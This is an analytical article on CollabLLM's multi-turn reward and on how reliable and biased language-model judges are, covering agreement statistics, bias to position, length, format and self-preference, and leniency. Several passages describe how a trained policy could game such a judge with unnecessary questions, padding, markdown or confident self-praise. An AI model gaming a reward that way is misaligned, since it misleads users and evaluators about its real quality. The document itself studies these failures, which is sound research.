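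If Claude 3.5 Sonnet both supplied the training reward and judged the evaluation, the reported interactivity gain is a gain on the training reward itself, measured on new conversations. If another model supplied the reward and Claude was used only for evaluation, the result would be somewhat more convincing. The two judges would still share any error that comes from the rubric, for instance from examples that associate good conversations with questions.

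Developers who use the verl recipe choose their own judge and may also use a different rubric. *How CollabLLM Redefines LLM Collaboration with Multi‑Turn Training*, from the cloud computing service Volcano Engine, reports that models trained with the recipe sometimes learned to produce nonsensical or repetitive text, and attributes this to coarse scores from the judge. It recommends combining the judge's score with task success and a penalty for token use, filtering out badly formatted replies, and using a finer rubric. That rubric averages three scores from 0 to 1, one for understanding and clarity, one for clarification, and one for the helpfulness of suggestions.

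Finer scores should produce fewer ties, but this rubric makes clarification a third of the grade. If a judge gives 0 for clarification whenever the assistant asks nothing, a perfect correction of the user's spelling can score at most 0.67. Under verl's token penalty, losing 0.33 is equivalent to adding about 3,300 tokens, far more than a short, pointless question would add.

Volcano Engine's sample settings also use the same model as both judge and user simulator. If that model is wrong about what users want, the error can affect both the simulated user's answers and the grade. The settings make the simulator's messages vary at random. They also turn off most of the randomness in the judge, which makes its scores less noisy but doesn't change their bias.

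### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues tested the models on writing documents, coding and solving difficult maths problems, again with GPT-4o-mini as the user. The two baselines are Base, the original model, and Proactive Base, the same model prompted to ask clarifying and follow-up questions. All scores in the table are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Model | Documents: BLEU | Documents: interactivity | Coding: tests passed | Coding: interactivity | Maths: accuracy | Maths: interactivity |
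|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 46.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| Proactive Base | 35.0 | 62.0 | 11.0 | 33.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 68.0 | 11.7 | 42.0 | 13.5 | 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82.0 | 12.3 | 46.7 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92.0 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 60.0 |

Online DPO had the highest interactivity on all three tasks. It also produced 8% less text than Proactive Base on documents, 13% less on coding and 18% less on maths.

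The headline figure is an average interactivity gain of 46.3% over the best baselines, based on gains of 48.3% on documents, 54.3% on coding and 36.4% on maths. However, the maths figure compares Online DPO's score of 60 with Base's 44, when the stronger baseline was Proactive Base at 46. Using Proactive Base lowers the maths gain to 30.4% and the average to about 44%, so the error is small and doesn't change the overall result.

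The improvement in task success was much smaller in absolute terms. If the maths test used the 200 problems that Wu and colleagues sampled, Proactive Base solved 25 and Online DPO solved 33. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the two results were independent samples. The improvement is more convincing across all three tasks, because each trained version beat both baselines on every one.

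We can roughly estimate how much each term of the reward improved between Proactive Base and Online DPO by putting the average test results into the formula with the coefficients used in training. This assumes that the test judge's scores resemble those used as the reward.

| Task | Gain from task success | Gain from fewer tokens | Gain from judge's score | Judge's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
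| Documents | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.300 | 89% |
| Coding | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.183 | 60% |
| Maths | 0.040 | 0 | 0.140 | 78% |

The maths saving counts as zero because both averages are above the cap. On all three tasks, most of the improvement in reward came from the judge's score.

The choice between the trained models also depends on the judge. On documents, PPO scored 1.7 BLEU points higher than Online DPO for closeness to the target articles and used the same number of tokens. Online DPO still gets the higher reward under the formula, 1.09 against 0.97, because it scored 14 points higher for interactivity. Someone who mainly wanted the finished article might prefer PPO.

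### Whether looking ahead helps

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the simulated continuations separately by training models for the document task with six different rewards. Three graded only the immediate reply, using a helpfulness judge, task success alone, or the full formula. The other three used the full formula with windows of one, two and three turns. Longer windows generally gave better results, but they chose two turns as a compromise between performance and the amount of computation.

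The most informative comparison is between the full formula with and without simulated turns, because nothing else differs. It supports the idea that a reply's value depends on what follows. But Wu and colleagues didn't test the simulations without the judge's score. Simulated turns scored only with BLEU and the token penalty might have improved the documents just as much, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the interactivity score contributed.

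Looking ahead can help, as in the coding example where the helpfulness judge preferred incorrect code to a clarifying question. Task success alone gave both replies zero, because one had the wrong code and the other had none. The full formula slightly favoured the question without simulated turns, and favoured it much more with two or three, because the assistant used the simulated user's answers to write correct code in those turns. In the other conversation, the simulated user objected to the unrequested steps, but the code was still incorrect at the end.

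In this case, tests on the finished code confirmed that the question had been useful. Documents have no comparable test because BLEU measures only shared wording, so the judge's opinion has more influence.

Wu and colleagues stress on the project's website that asking is not always better than answering and that the right choice depends on the objective. They say asking is essential in the game 20 Questions, but describe repeated questions without progress as inefficient in most real situations. The multiturn-aware reward can teach this distinction only if its terms reflect it. If the judge gives credit for pointless questions, simulating more turns won't correct that.

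### Why the interactivity gain is weak evidence

Training raises the judge's score, which includes the judge's bias as well as true quality. The score alone can't show whether the increase of 0.30 on documents between Proactive Base and Online DPO comes entirely from better conversation or, for example, 0.10 from better conversation and 0.20 from extra credit for asking questions.

The gain shows that the policy learned to produce conversations that score well. The same result from a model that had not been trained on the score would be better evidence of interactivity, because its training would not have favoured replies that the judge overrates.

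Proactive Base gives some reason to suspect that the judge gives credit for unnecessary questions. A prompt alone raised the model's interactivity score on documents from 46 to 62. Wu and colleagues observed that this model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, which evidently didn't prevent the increase. Its BLEU score also rose, from 32.2 to 35.0, so part of the improvement was probably real.

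The other simulated results are only a limited check, because task success and token count are also terms in the reward. Still, correct answers and working code are hard to fake, and the gains in both are the best sign in these tests that the assistant became more useful. The lower token counts show that the policy didn't simply add questions to replies of the same length. But a question is usually shorter than a draft, so an assistant could ask more needless questions and still produce less text.

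The tests are also limited because GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, so the policy may have learned habits that suit this simulator but not real people. Stronger evidence has to come from measures that depend on neither the reward nor the simulation, such as the ratings in Wu and colleagues' study with 201 people.

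## How far judges agree with people and with themselves

A judge's report that interactivity improved means more if people would grade the same conversations in much the same way. Researchers test this by comparing grades, but they can be testing any of three things:

- Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same grade when it grades the same conversation again.
- Agreement between raters is how closely two graders match on the same conversations. The graders can be a judge and a person, two people, or two judges.
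- Validity is how far a score tracks the quality it is named after.

Repeatability and agreement are both forms of reliability, and researchers can calculate them directly from the grades. They can't calculate validity this way because nobody can observe true quality, so they usually use agreement with people as a substitute.

### Repeatable judges can still be wrong

Repeatability depends only on noise. A judge that gave every conversation a 2 would be perfectly repeatable and useless.

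Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured how closely model judges agree with themselves and with people on the same material. GPT-2, a small, old language model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people graded each answer from 0 to 100. Two open models small enough to run locally graded each answer three times with one rubric.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
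| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average points above the human score | 23.0 | 9.5 |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The low correlations here mean the judges often disagreed with people about which answers were better. The more repeatable judge agreed with people less. Both judges also scored generously, but that alone would not lower the correlation.

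The two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.53, more than either judge's did with people's. Judges can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

These judges were small models grading short answers rather than conversations. The nine people agreed with each other almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967, so human disagreement can't explain the result here. However, people rarely agree so closely about conversations.

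### Why raw agreement can mislead

The simplest way to compare a judge with a person is to count how often they give the same grade. But two graders can match by luck, and this happens more often when one grade is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of conversations on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own mix of grades but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

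In an invented example, a person and a judge each grade 100 conversations and give 90 of them the top grade.

| | Judge: top grade | Judge: lower grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: top grade | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Person: lower grade | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 83 + 3 = 86 conversations, so pₒ is 0.86. By chance, both would give the top grade 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and a lower grade 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22.

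The judge marked down only 3 of the 10 conversations that the person marked down. If it had given every conversation the top grade, raw agreement would have risen to 90% and kappa would have dropped to 0. If both graders had instead given the top grade to half the conversations and still agreed on 86% of them, kappa would have been 0.72.

On longer scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In the common quadratic version, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

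*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of emotional-support conversations that continue over many sessions. GPT-4o graded the assistants from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared its grades with people's on a sample of 30 dialogues. For an assistant that looked up relevant earlier sessions, the judge and the people gave the same grade 86.7% of the time, but weighted kappa was 0.19. For an assistant that received the full history, exact agreement was lower, at 70%, but kappa was higher, at 0.57.

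Chen and colleagues treat exact agreement as a better guide than kappa, which they say was artificially low because people gave the first assistant the top grade so often. They have a point, because with only about four mismatches in 30 dialogues, one changed grade can move kappa a lot. But exact agreement is no better evidence that the judge can recognise a worse conversation. The sample contained too few bad conversations to test this, and a judge that gave every dialogue a 5 would probably have matched people's grades about as often.

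Training can create the same situation. As a policy improves, more of its conversations get the top grade, and most of CollabLLM's document conversations probably did. Raw agreement with people can then stay high even as the judge gets worse at identifying what still needs improving.

### Agreement on whole conversations

The evidence closest to CollabLLM's setting comes from some of the same researchers. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used one of nine assistants, 450 for maths tutoring and 459 for writing documents. The 107 participants typically spent more than 20 minutes on a conversation and then rated the interaction from 1 to 10.

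GPT-4o rated the same conversations on the same scale, and the Spearman correlation between its ratings and the users' was 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether one grader is more generous.

These figures are high, but they measure agreement on group averages, not on single conversations. For each task, Dou and colleagues sorted the conversations into 27 groups of about 16, with each group combining one assistant with one difficulty level or document type. Some of the agreement may come from the judge and the users both giving lower ratings on harder problems. That kind of agreement would not help in choosing between two replies to the same problem.

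A related test shows the effect of averaging. Simulated users replaced people, and GPT-4o rated the new conversations. The table gives Spearman correlations with the original human ratings, with ranges covering different ways of simulating the user.

| What the correlation compares | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.24 to 0.38 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Averages for the 27 groups | 0.55 to 0.77 | 0.26 to 0.71 |
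| Averages for the nine assistants | 0.85 to 0.97 | 0.17 to 0.47 |

The single-conversation figures understate the judge's ability, because it rated a simulated conversation that may have gone differently from the person's. Still, for tutoring, the same judge and simulators look poor or excellent depending on how much averaging the researchers do.

Averaging did not help in the same way for documents, probably because users rated most of the assistants about equally. Seven of the nine had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so their order may be largely chance. The other two, both versions of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, averaged 7.45 and 5.92. With the plainest simulator, the Spearman correlation across assistants was only 0.27, while the ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the gaps into account, was 0.86. The judge gave the two weak assistants lower scores but didn't rank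 the other seven in the same order as users did.

King and Flanigan (2026) also found in *Dialogue-SWEBench* that a judge ranked systems better than its agreement on single dialogues would suggest. They tested 12 coding assistants on software problems that a simulated user described in conversation. The judge, Google's Gemma 4, graded each dialogue from 1 to 3 for naturalness and coherence. Coherence is closer to interactivity because it covers whether the assistant avoids redundant messages and asks for clarification when needed.

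The study compared the judge's grades with human grades on 360 dialogues, 30 from each of 12 assistants. For coherence, agreement was moderate, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.51, but the judge put 84.3% of pairs of assistants in the same order as people did, compared with 50% for guessing. For naturalness, kappa was 0.70 and the judge put every pair in the same order as people did.

King and Flanigan's ranking results include only pairs of assistants that people rated significantly differently. Twelve assistants form 66 pairs, of which 51 qualified for coherence and 42 for naturalness. The results therefore exclude the closest pairs, where a judge is most likely to get the order wrong.

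### Ranking assistants and ranking replies

An assistant's average score is more accurate than a single grade because random errors partly cancel. If a judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale, the chance of ranking two assistants correctly depends on how far apart their true scores are and how many times each is graded.

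| Comparison | True gap | Gradings for each | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assistants | 0.5 | 50 | 99% |
| Two assistants | 0.5 | 1 | 64% |
| Two replies from one policy | 0.2 | 3 | 60% |

The gaps are invented, but CollabLLM does simulate three continuations of each reply, which matches the three gradings here. With the same size of error, a judge is almost always right in the first comparison but right only slightly more often than chance in the last.

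Training depends on comparisons like the last one, between similar replies to the same user message. Recognising a weak assistant or a hard problem doesn't help the judge in these comparisons. A developer can fairly easily average an assistant's scores over more conversations, but each extra grading of a reply in CollabLLM requires simulating another continuation of the conversation.

Training can still work when a judge makes random errors, which slow learning but partly cancel over thousands of comparisons. Bias doesn't cancel, so a judge biased toward one assistant's style can rank that assistant too high with great confidence.

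*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) tested judges on a task closer to what training needs. It simulated 9,000 hotel and restaurant bookings in which the user had a personality, such as anxious or disagreeable. From pairs of dialogues with the same type of user, two judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, chose the one the user would find more satisfying. The dialogues in each pair differed in how much the assistant knew about the user's personality.

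The researchers then showed 175 of the pairs to people, with two annotators for each pair. The table gives the average for the two judges.

| | Judge and person | Person and person |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with ties included | 59.0% | 47.4% |
| Kappa with ties included | 0.337 | 0.189 |
| Agreement without ties | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| Kappa without ties | 0.525 | 0.304 |

The judges also rarely called a tie. Gemma 4 did so in 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%, while people chose "about the same" in 22% of their ratings. When two replies are equally good, a judge may choose between them by some irrelevant feature, such as length. This would bias DPO training, whereas random choices would only add noise.

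A separate measure in this study shows that averaging can hide large disagreements between judges. Both judges rated from 1 to 5 how well the assistant adapted to the user's personality. When the assistant had no information about personality, Gemma 4's average was 1.38 and GPT-5-mini's was 3.06. Across combinations of model, task and personality, their scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.15. Yet they agreed closely, at 0.92, on which personalities' scores rose most when the assistant was told the user's personality. A researcher could reach much the same conclusion with either judge, but a policy trained on the raw scores would receive quite different rewards depending on the judge.

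### When a judge seems to beat people

The judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. A grader can get this result by being consistent, without any special insight, so it doesn't show that the judges were better than people.

Suppose each annotator has a 78% chance of choosing the more popular dialogue in any pair. Two annotators agree when both pick the popular one or both pick the other, which happens 0.78² + 0.22² = 66% of the time. A judge that always picked the popular one would agree with each annotator 78% of the time. These figures are close to the 65.1% and 76.3% that Shoaeinaeini and colleagues found without ties. Under this simple assumption, their judges were good at predicting the popular choice, which is useful, but the comparison can't show that they understood the dialogues better than people did.

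GPT-4 agreed with human voters 85% of the time on MT-Bench. The voters agreed with each other 81% of the time, so by the same arithmetic, a judge that always made the most popular choice could have agreed with them about 89% of the time.

Comparing a judge with a pooled label can mislead in a similar way. A pooled label combines several people's ratings, usually as an average or median. Pooling cancels some of the individual raters' errors, so the label is easier to match than any one person's rating. If researchers compare the judge with the pooled label but compare people only with each other, the judge has an unfair advantage.

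*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured this advantage by giving people the same easier target, comparing each human rater's ratings with the median of the others'. The data were code summaries, descriptions of code changes and ratings of code readability, not conversations, but the same statistical problem arises wherever raters disagree. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle more than two raters.

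| Ratings | Judge and pooled label | People with each other | Held-out person and pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| How well a message explains why code changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, only messages that people disputed | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The judge does worse than a held-out person in the first two rows, although the difference for readability was not statistically significant. On disputed messages it does slightly better, but that difference was not significant either. Comparing the judge with the middle column instead makes it appear to do better than people in all three rows.

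Selecting disputed items gives the judge another false advantage, because the items are chosen for disagreement among people's ratings, without regard to the judge's. He et al. tested the effect by putting a person in the judge's place. They selected code summaries on which two other people disagreed, then compared the first person's ratings with theirs. The first person appeared to beat the human baseline by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo in the same test.

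Human disagreement doesn't explain all of the judges' errors. Even when all three raters gave a code summary the same grade for content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was only 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python. The researchers repeated the tests with three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, using the original prompts, and found no consistent improvement over the older judges. They did not try prompts written for the newer models, which might have helped.

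People disagree partly because raters make mistakes, such as when they are tired or misread the rubric, and partly because they want different things. When the user with the broken heating asks for a letter, one person would like to be asked two questions first, while another would rather correct a draft. Pooling their ratings into a single label removes this difference, so a policy trained to match that label would learn the more popular behaviour even if the judge were perfect.

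### Users and onlookers

In *SimulatorArena*, people rated conversations they had taken part in. In the persona-guided study, they read dialogues between two programs and guessed what the simulated user would prefer, so the study did not measure any real user's satisfaction. A judge is also an onlooker, with access to the text but not to the time a user spent answering or what the user had hoped for. If the assistant asks twice how long the heating has been off, an onlooker might think it thorough, but a user who has already answered is more likely to be annoyed.

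Users' own ratings vary widely. Dou and colleagues found 186 cases in which two people had worked on the same document topic with the same assistant. Their ratings of the interaction differed in 78.5% of these cases, and by more than one point in 41.9%. In 34 similar tutoring cases, the figures were 85.3% and 55.9%. Each person had a separate conversation, so these differences reflect both how the conversations went and what the users wanted.

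Judges have much more trouble predicting a user's rating of a single reply. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, with 6,474 replies from Chinese-language conversations about planning recipes, gifts, travel and learning. The 90 users had rated the replies themselves from 1 to 5. Judges that knew nothing about the individual user reached Spearman correlations of only 0.11 to 0.16 with those ratings.

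The judge model was Qwen3-8B, which is small, so a larger model might do better. Wang and colleagues also gave the judge a summary of how the same person had rated replies in other kinds of task, then adjusted its scores to fit that person's usual range, which raised the correlation to 0.37. With both kinds of help, larger judge models did better still in a test on 20 of the users, but agreement remained moderate, with a quadratic weighted kappa of up to 0.42.

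These results can't be compared directly with the 0.83 and 0.89 from *SimulatorArena*, which came from a stronger judge and from averages over many whole conversations. Neither study had outside annotators also rate the users' conversations, so neither shows how much of a judge's error comes from rating a conversation it took no part in.

Part of the improvement from knowing the user may also be useless for training. A much simpler method, which predicted each rating from the same user's ratings of similar past replies, reached 0.35, almost as high as the judge with the user summary. This suggests that the user's history helps largely by showing how generously that person usually rates. That helps to predict a rating, but it is the same for every reply to one user, so it can't show which of two replies is better. The users' ratings can't show this directly either, because each user rated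 only the reply they received.

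## Systematic biases of language-model judges

To test a judge for bias, researchers change one feature, such as the order of two replies, and keep everything else the same. If they can't change that feature alone, they compare the judge's ratings with those that people or other judges give the same text.

Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported that language-model judges favour replies in a certain position, longer replies and their own replies. Researchers have since tested newer models, identified more biases and found that some early measurements did not separate bias from real differences in quality.

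### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two replies may favour one because of its place in the prompt. Researchers call this position bias, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues documented it in 2023. The usual test is to show the judge the pair in both orders. If the reply shown first wins both times, the order decided the verdict.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges from 2024 and 2025. The judges compared pairs of identical replies, for which the right verdict is a tie. The share of verdicts for the first reply minus the share for the second was at most 0.04, where 1 would mean that the first reply always won.

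Identical replies are an easy test, though, because a judge can detect that they match. Order probably matters more when two replies differ but are about equally good. Soumik also cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark in which eight of nine judges tended to answer "A" whatever the pair. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that read images as well as text, found that some changed their verdicts when the order was reversed. Swapping the labels on the options can also change the verdict, which *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) calls "selection bias".

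The judge in CollabLLM grades one conversation at a time, so position bias can't affect its interactivity score. The bias could affect DPO pairs built from direct comparisons if the developer always lists, say, the newest policy's reply first. Randomizing the order of the replies turns the bias into noise.

### Length

Verbosity bias, which Saito and colleagues described in 2023, is a preference for longer text that is no better. To isolate it, Soumik paired 50 replies with padded versions about 2.8 times as long and calculated the same kind of score as for position bias. The table also shows results from a similar test of formatting. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted reply, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

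| Judge | Longer reply | Formatted reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges favoured padding. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter reply, but its score of −0.12 over 50 pairs could easily be chance. In a separate test, one reply in each pair was cut short, and all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise missing content.

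The association with length is strong when newer models judge conversations. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each played a doctor interviewing a simulated patient in 200 cases. The same models then ranked the eight conversations for each case. A doubling in length was associated with a rank 1.7 places better when the judges saw only the first two messages, and 2.7 to 3.0 places better when they saw four to eight.

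These figures compare conversations about the same case and account for which model played the doctor. They are still only correlations, and a longer interview may contain more useful questions. Ansari and colleagues describe a clearer sign of bias from Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), who found that long medical answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

Length may also affect grades for engagement, which is closer to interactivity. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, had GPT-4o grade chatbots in emotionally difficult conversations. They concluded that two Llama-based chatbots earned inflated engagement scores with long, repetitive replies. Their averages only partly support this. One of the two, Llama-2-7b-chat, wrote about 170 tokens per reply and scored 7.5 out of 10, slightly above the 7.2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which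 wrote 70 tokens. But the other scored only 6.8, and GPT-4o scored 8.2 with 64 tokens per reply.

An interactivity rubric that asks for "all relevant questions" gives longer replies an extra advantage, because they have room for more questions, options and offers of help. If a user's heating is broken, a judge that rewards length would score a reply that asks six questions above one that asks only the two that matter.

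### Format and style

Wu and Aji reported in 2024 that judges respond to style as well as content. Soumik's test compared two replies with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the symbols that chat programs display as headings, bold text and bullet points. Formatting had a larger effect than position for every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, which would mean it had chosen markdown 88 times out of 100 if there were no ties.

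Formatting can make text easier to read, so some preference for it might be legitimate. To check this, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o was close to that at 53%, but the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap for those four judges is wide.

In a conversation, this bias could raise an assistant's grade for putting its two questions about the heating in a bulleted list under a bold heading. The list tells the user nothing more than a sentence asking the same questions would, and the user may find it oddly formal.

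### The judge's own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own text. Family preference is the same tendency towards text from related models, such as those from the same company. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Researchers still disagree about how much of the measured effect is real.

A judge model can look biased toward its own replies when they are in fact better. Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own replies with another model's and chooses its own 70 times. If its replies are better in 65 of the pairs, bias accounts for 5 of its choices, but a researcher who assumed an even split would attribute 20 to bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing the judge's scores for its own replies with outside "gold" judgments of the same replies.

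*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that gets a question wrong is often also bad at grading answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer by guessing. The paper therefore measured how often the judge chose a different model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted as self-preference only how much more often it chose its own.

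For example, on a test of general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse replies a 39% chance of winning and other models' worse replies about 32%, which leaves 7 points of self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed 89.6% of the effect that earlier methods would have reported. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiments on news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own worse summaries less often than other models', by 18 points on one set of articles and 23 on another.

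Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Most of the judges in these experiments were released in 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current judges.

Ansari and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that newer judges favour their own text. Besides the patient interviews, their eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the rank a judge gave its own answer and the average rank the other seven judges gave it. If a judge ranked its own answer second and the others ranked it fourth on average, the bias is 2 places.

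The judges favored their own writing by an average of 1.22 places for single answers and 0.53 to 0.62 places for conversations. All eight showed this bias on single answers, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Good writing can't explain the bias, because every judge ranked the same text. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers, yet each ranked its own higher than the other judges did.

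This method can hide self-preference in a very strong model. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, while the other judges ranked it about second on average. Favoring itself could therefore raise its rank by only about one place, and its measured bias was 0.97.

The method also treats the other judges as the standard, and doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. A model may write and grade answers by the same unusual criteria. It would then rank its own answers higher than other judges do, even without recognising them as its own. Naming the author of each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, which suggests that shared style or taste matters more than recognition.

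Three studies of conversations found little or no self-preference:

- Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, tested 22 model configurations on long Chinese conversations. Three judges marked whether each reply met specific requirements. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how capable each model was, judges gave models from their own family an extra 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).
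- Dou and colleagues checked five candidate judges for *SimulatorArena* and found no sign that any of them overrated its own conversations.
- Deng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with people's. It was no more generous to its own replies than to other models'. Gemini 2.5 gave GPT-4o's replies a higher average than GPT-4o did, 8.0 against 7.8.

The type of grading may explain part of the difference. Checking whether a reply includes a required price is mostly factual, while ranking eight answers by overall quality depends more on taste. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Pombal and colleagues (2026), cited by Ansari and colleagues, found self-preference even when judges used objective yes-or-no criteria.

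Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models favour their own work when there is no writing style to recognise. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, then graded one another's choices. A simple program could still identify which model had made a set of choices 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. But after the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and removed two judges that barely varied their grades, average self-preference fell to almost zero. This supports the idea that self-preference in ordinary text comes largely from style, though choosing story elements is very different from conversation.

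Ansari and colleagues measured family preference at 1.27 ranking places, but their figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it also reflects self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this by never having a judge grade its own text.

If a judge adds the same bonus to every reply from its own model family, the bonus cancels out in training. But some of the policy's replies may resemble the judge's own writing more than others, and a judge that favours familiar text would then push the policy towards the judge's style. Family preference is also a problem when developers compare the interactivity of finished assistants from different companies.

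### Warm tone

A judge can score replies higher for sympathy, praise or enthusiasm that doesn't help the user. Researchers can isolate this bias by adding or removing warm phrases and leaving the rest of the reply unchanged. They can also look for assistants whose replies a judge rates higher than people do.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, took the second approach with EYT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations with simulated users. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's empathy 0.82 points higher than people did on a five-point scale. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for Claude's "florid empathic style". The judge also rated the other models higher than people did, and the average difference across all nine models was about 0.4 points, so roughly half of Claude's 0.82-point difference is specific to Claude.

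This evidence comes from a pilot with five annotators and 59 replies, only six or seven per model. The annotators could see the judge's scores, which probably pulled their ratings towards those scores and made the gap look smaller. When Gong and colleagues replaced the judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a few conversations, Claude's empathy score fell by 61 points out of 100, while the average fall across the tested models was 11. The changes for individual models ranged from that fall of 61 to a rise of 31, so the two judges seem to have applied different criteria for empathy, although Gong and colleagues describe the change as a general shift in generosity.

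In the study by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4o's grades correlated with people's at 0.65 for empathy, but only 0.38 for how specific and engaging a conversation was. A judge grading engagement may therefore partly grade warmth, which it recognises more reliably. This could raise the score of the purely sympathetic reply about the cold flat from 1 to 2.

### Confident self-praise

An assistant can also praise its own reply, for example by ending the letter with "This covers everything your landlord needs to know." A researcher could measure how this affects the judge's scores by adding that sentence to some copies of a reply and comparing their scores with those of the unchanged copies. None of the studies above ran this test, so they don't directly estimate the effect.

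In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a set of story elements was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of its true source. The same sets scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when labelled as the judge's own. All ten judges gave higher scores under that label, and the true source made no measurable difference. Chae and colleagues also describe earlier work in which judges gave more credit to text labelled as an expert's than to text labelled as a language model's.

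So a short statement about a text can change its score even though the text stays the same. In these experiments the statement came from the researchers, and a judge might give less weight to an assistant's claim about its own work. But an interactivity rubric still gives the assistant an incentive to make such claims, because the top grade requires it to address the user's needs clearly. The assistant could write "I now have all the details I need", which closely matches that wording, even if it never asked about the repair deadline.

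### Lenient and bunched scores

A lenient judge gives higher grades than people do. In the EYT-Bench pilot, the judge's average scores were 5 to 9 points out of 100 higher than people's, depending on the quality being graded. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, one of the three judges, Qwen 3.6, gave scores about 3 to 4 points higher than the other two did. All three still ranked the 22 configurations almost identically, so leniency alone had little effect on the rankings.

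The judges' average scores were closest, within 2.7 points, on whether a model had picked out the right objects. They differed by 9.6 points on whether the model had correctly waited for certain conditions before acting. Grading interactivity involves a similar judgment, because the judge has to decide whether the assistant should have asked before it wrote the letter.

Leniency does more damage when the scores bunch at the top. When Dou and colleagues used simulated users to test 18 assistants on writing documents, 17 of the assistants averaged between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for interaction. The judge's separate ratings of the finished documents ranged from 7.50 to 8.96. Some of the bunching may be accurate, since people also rated most of the assistants about equally on this task.

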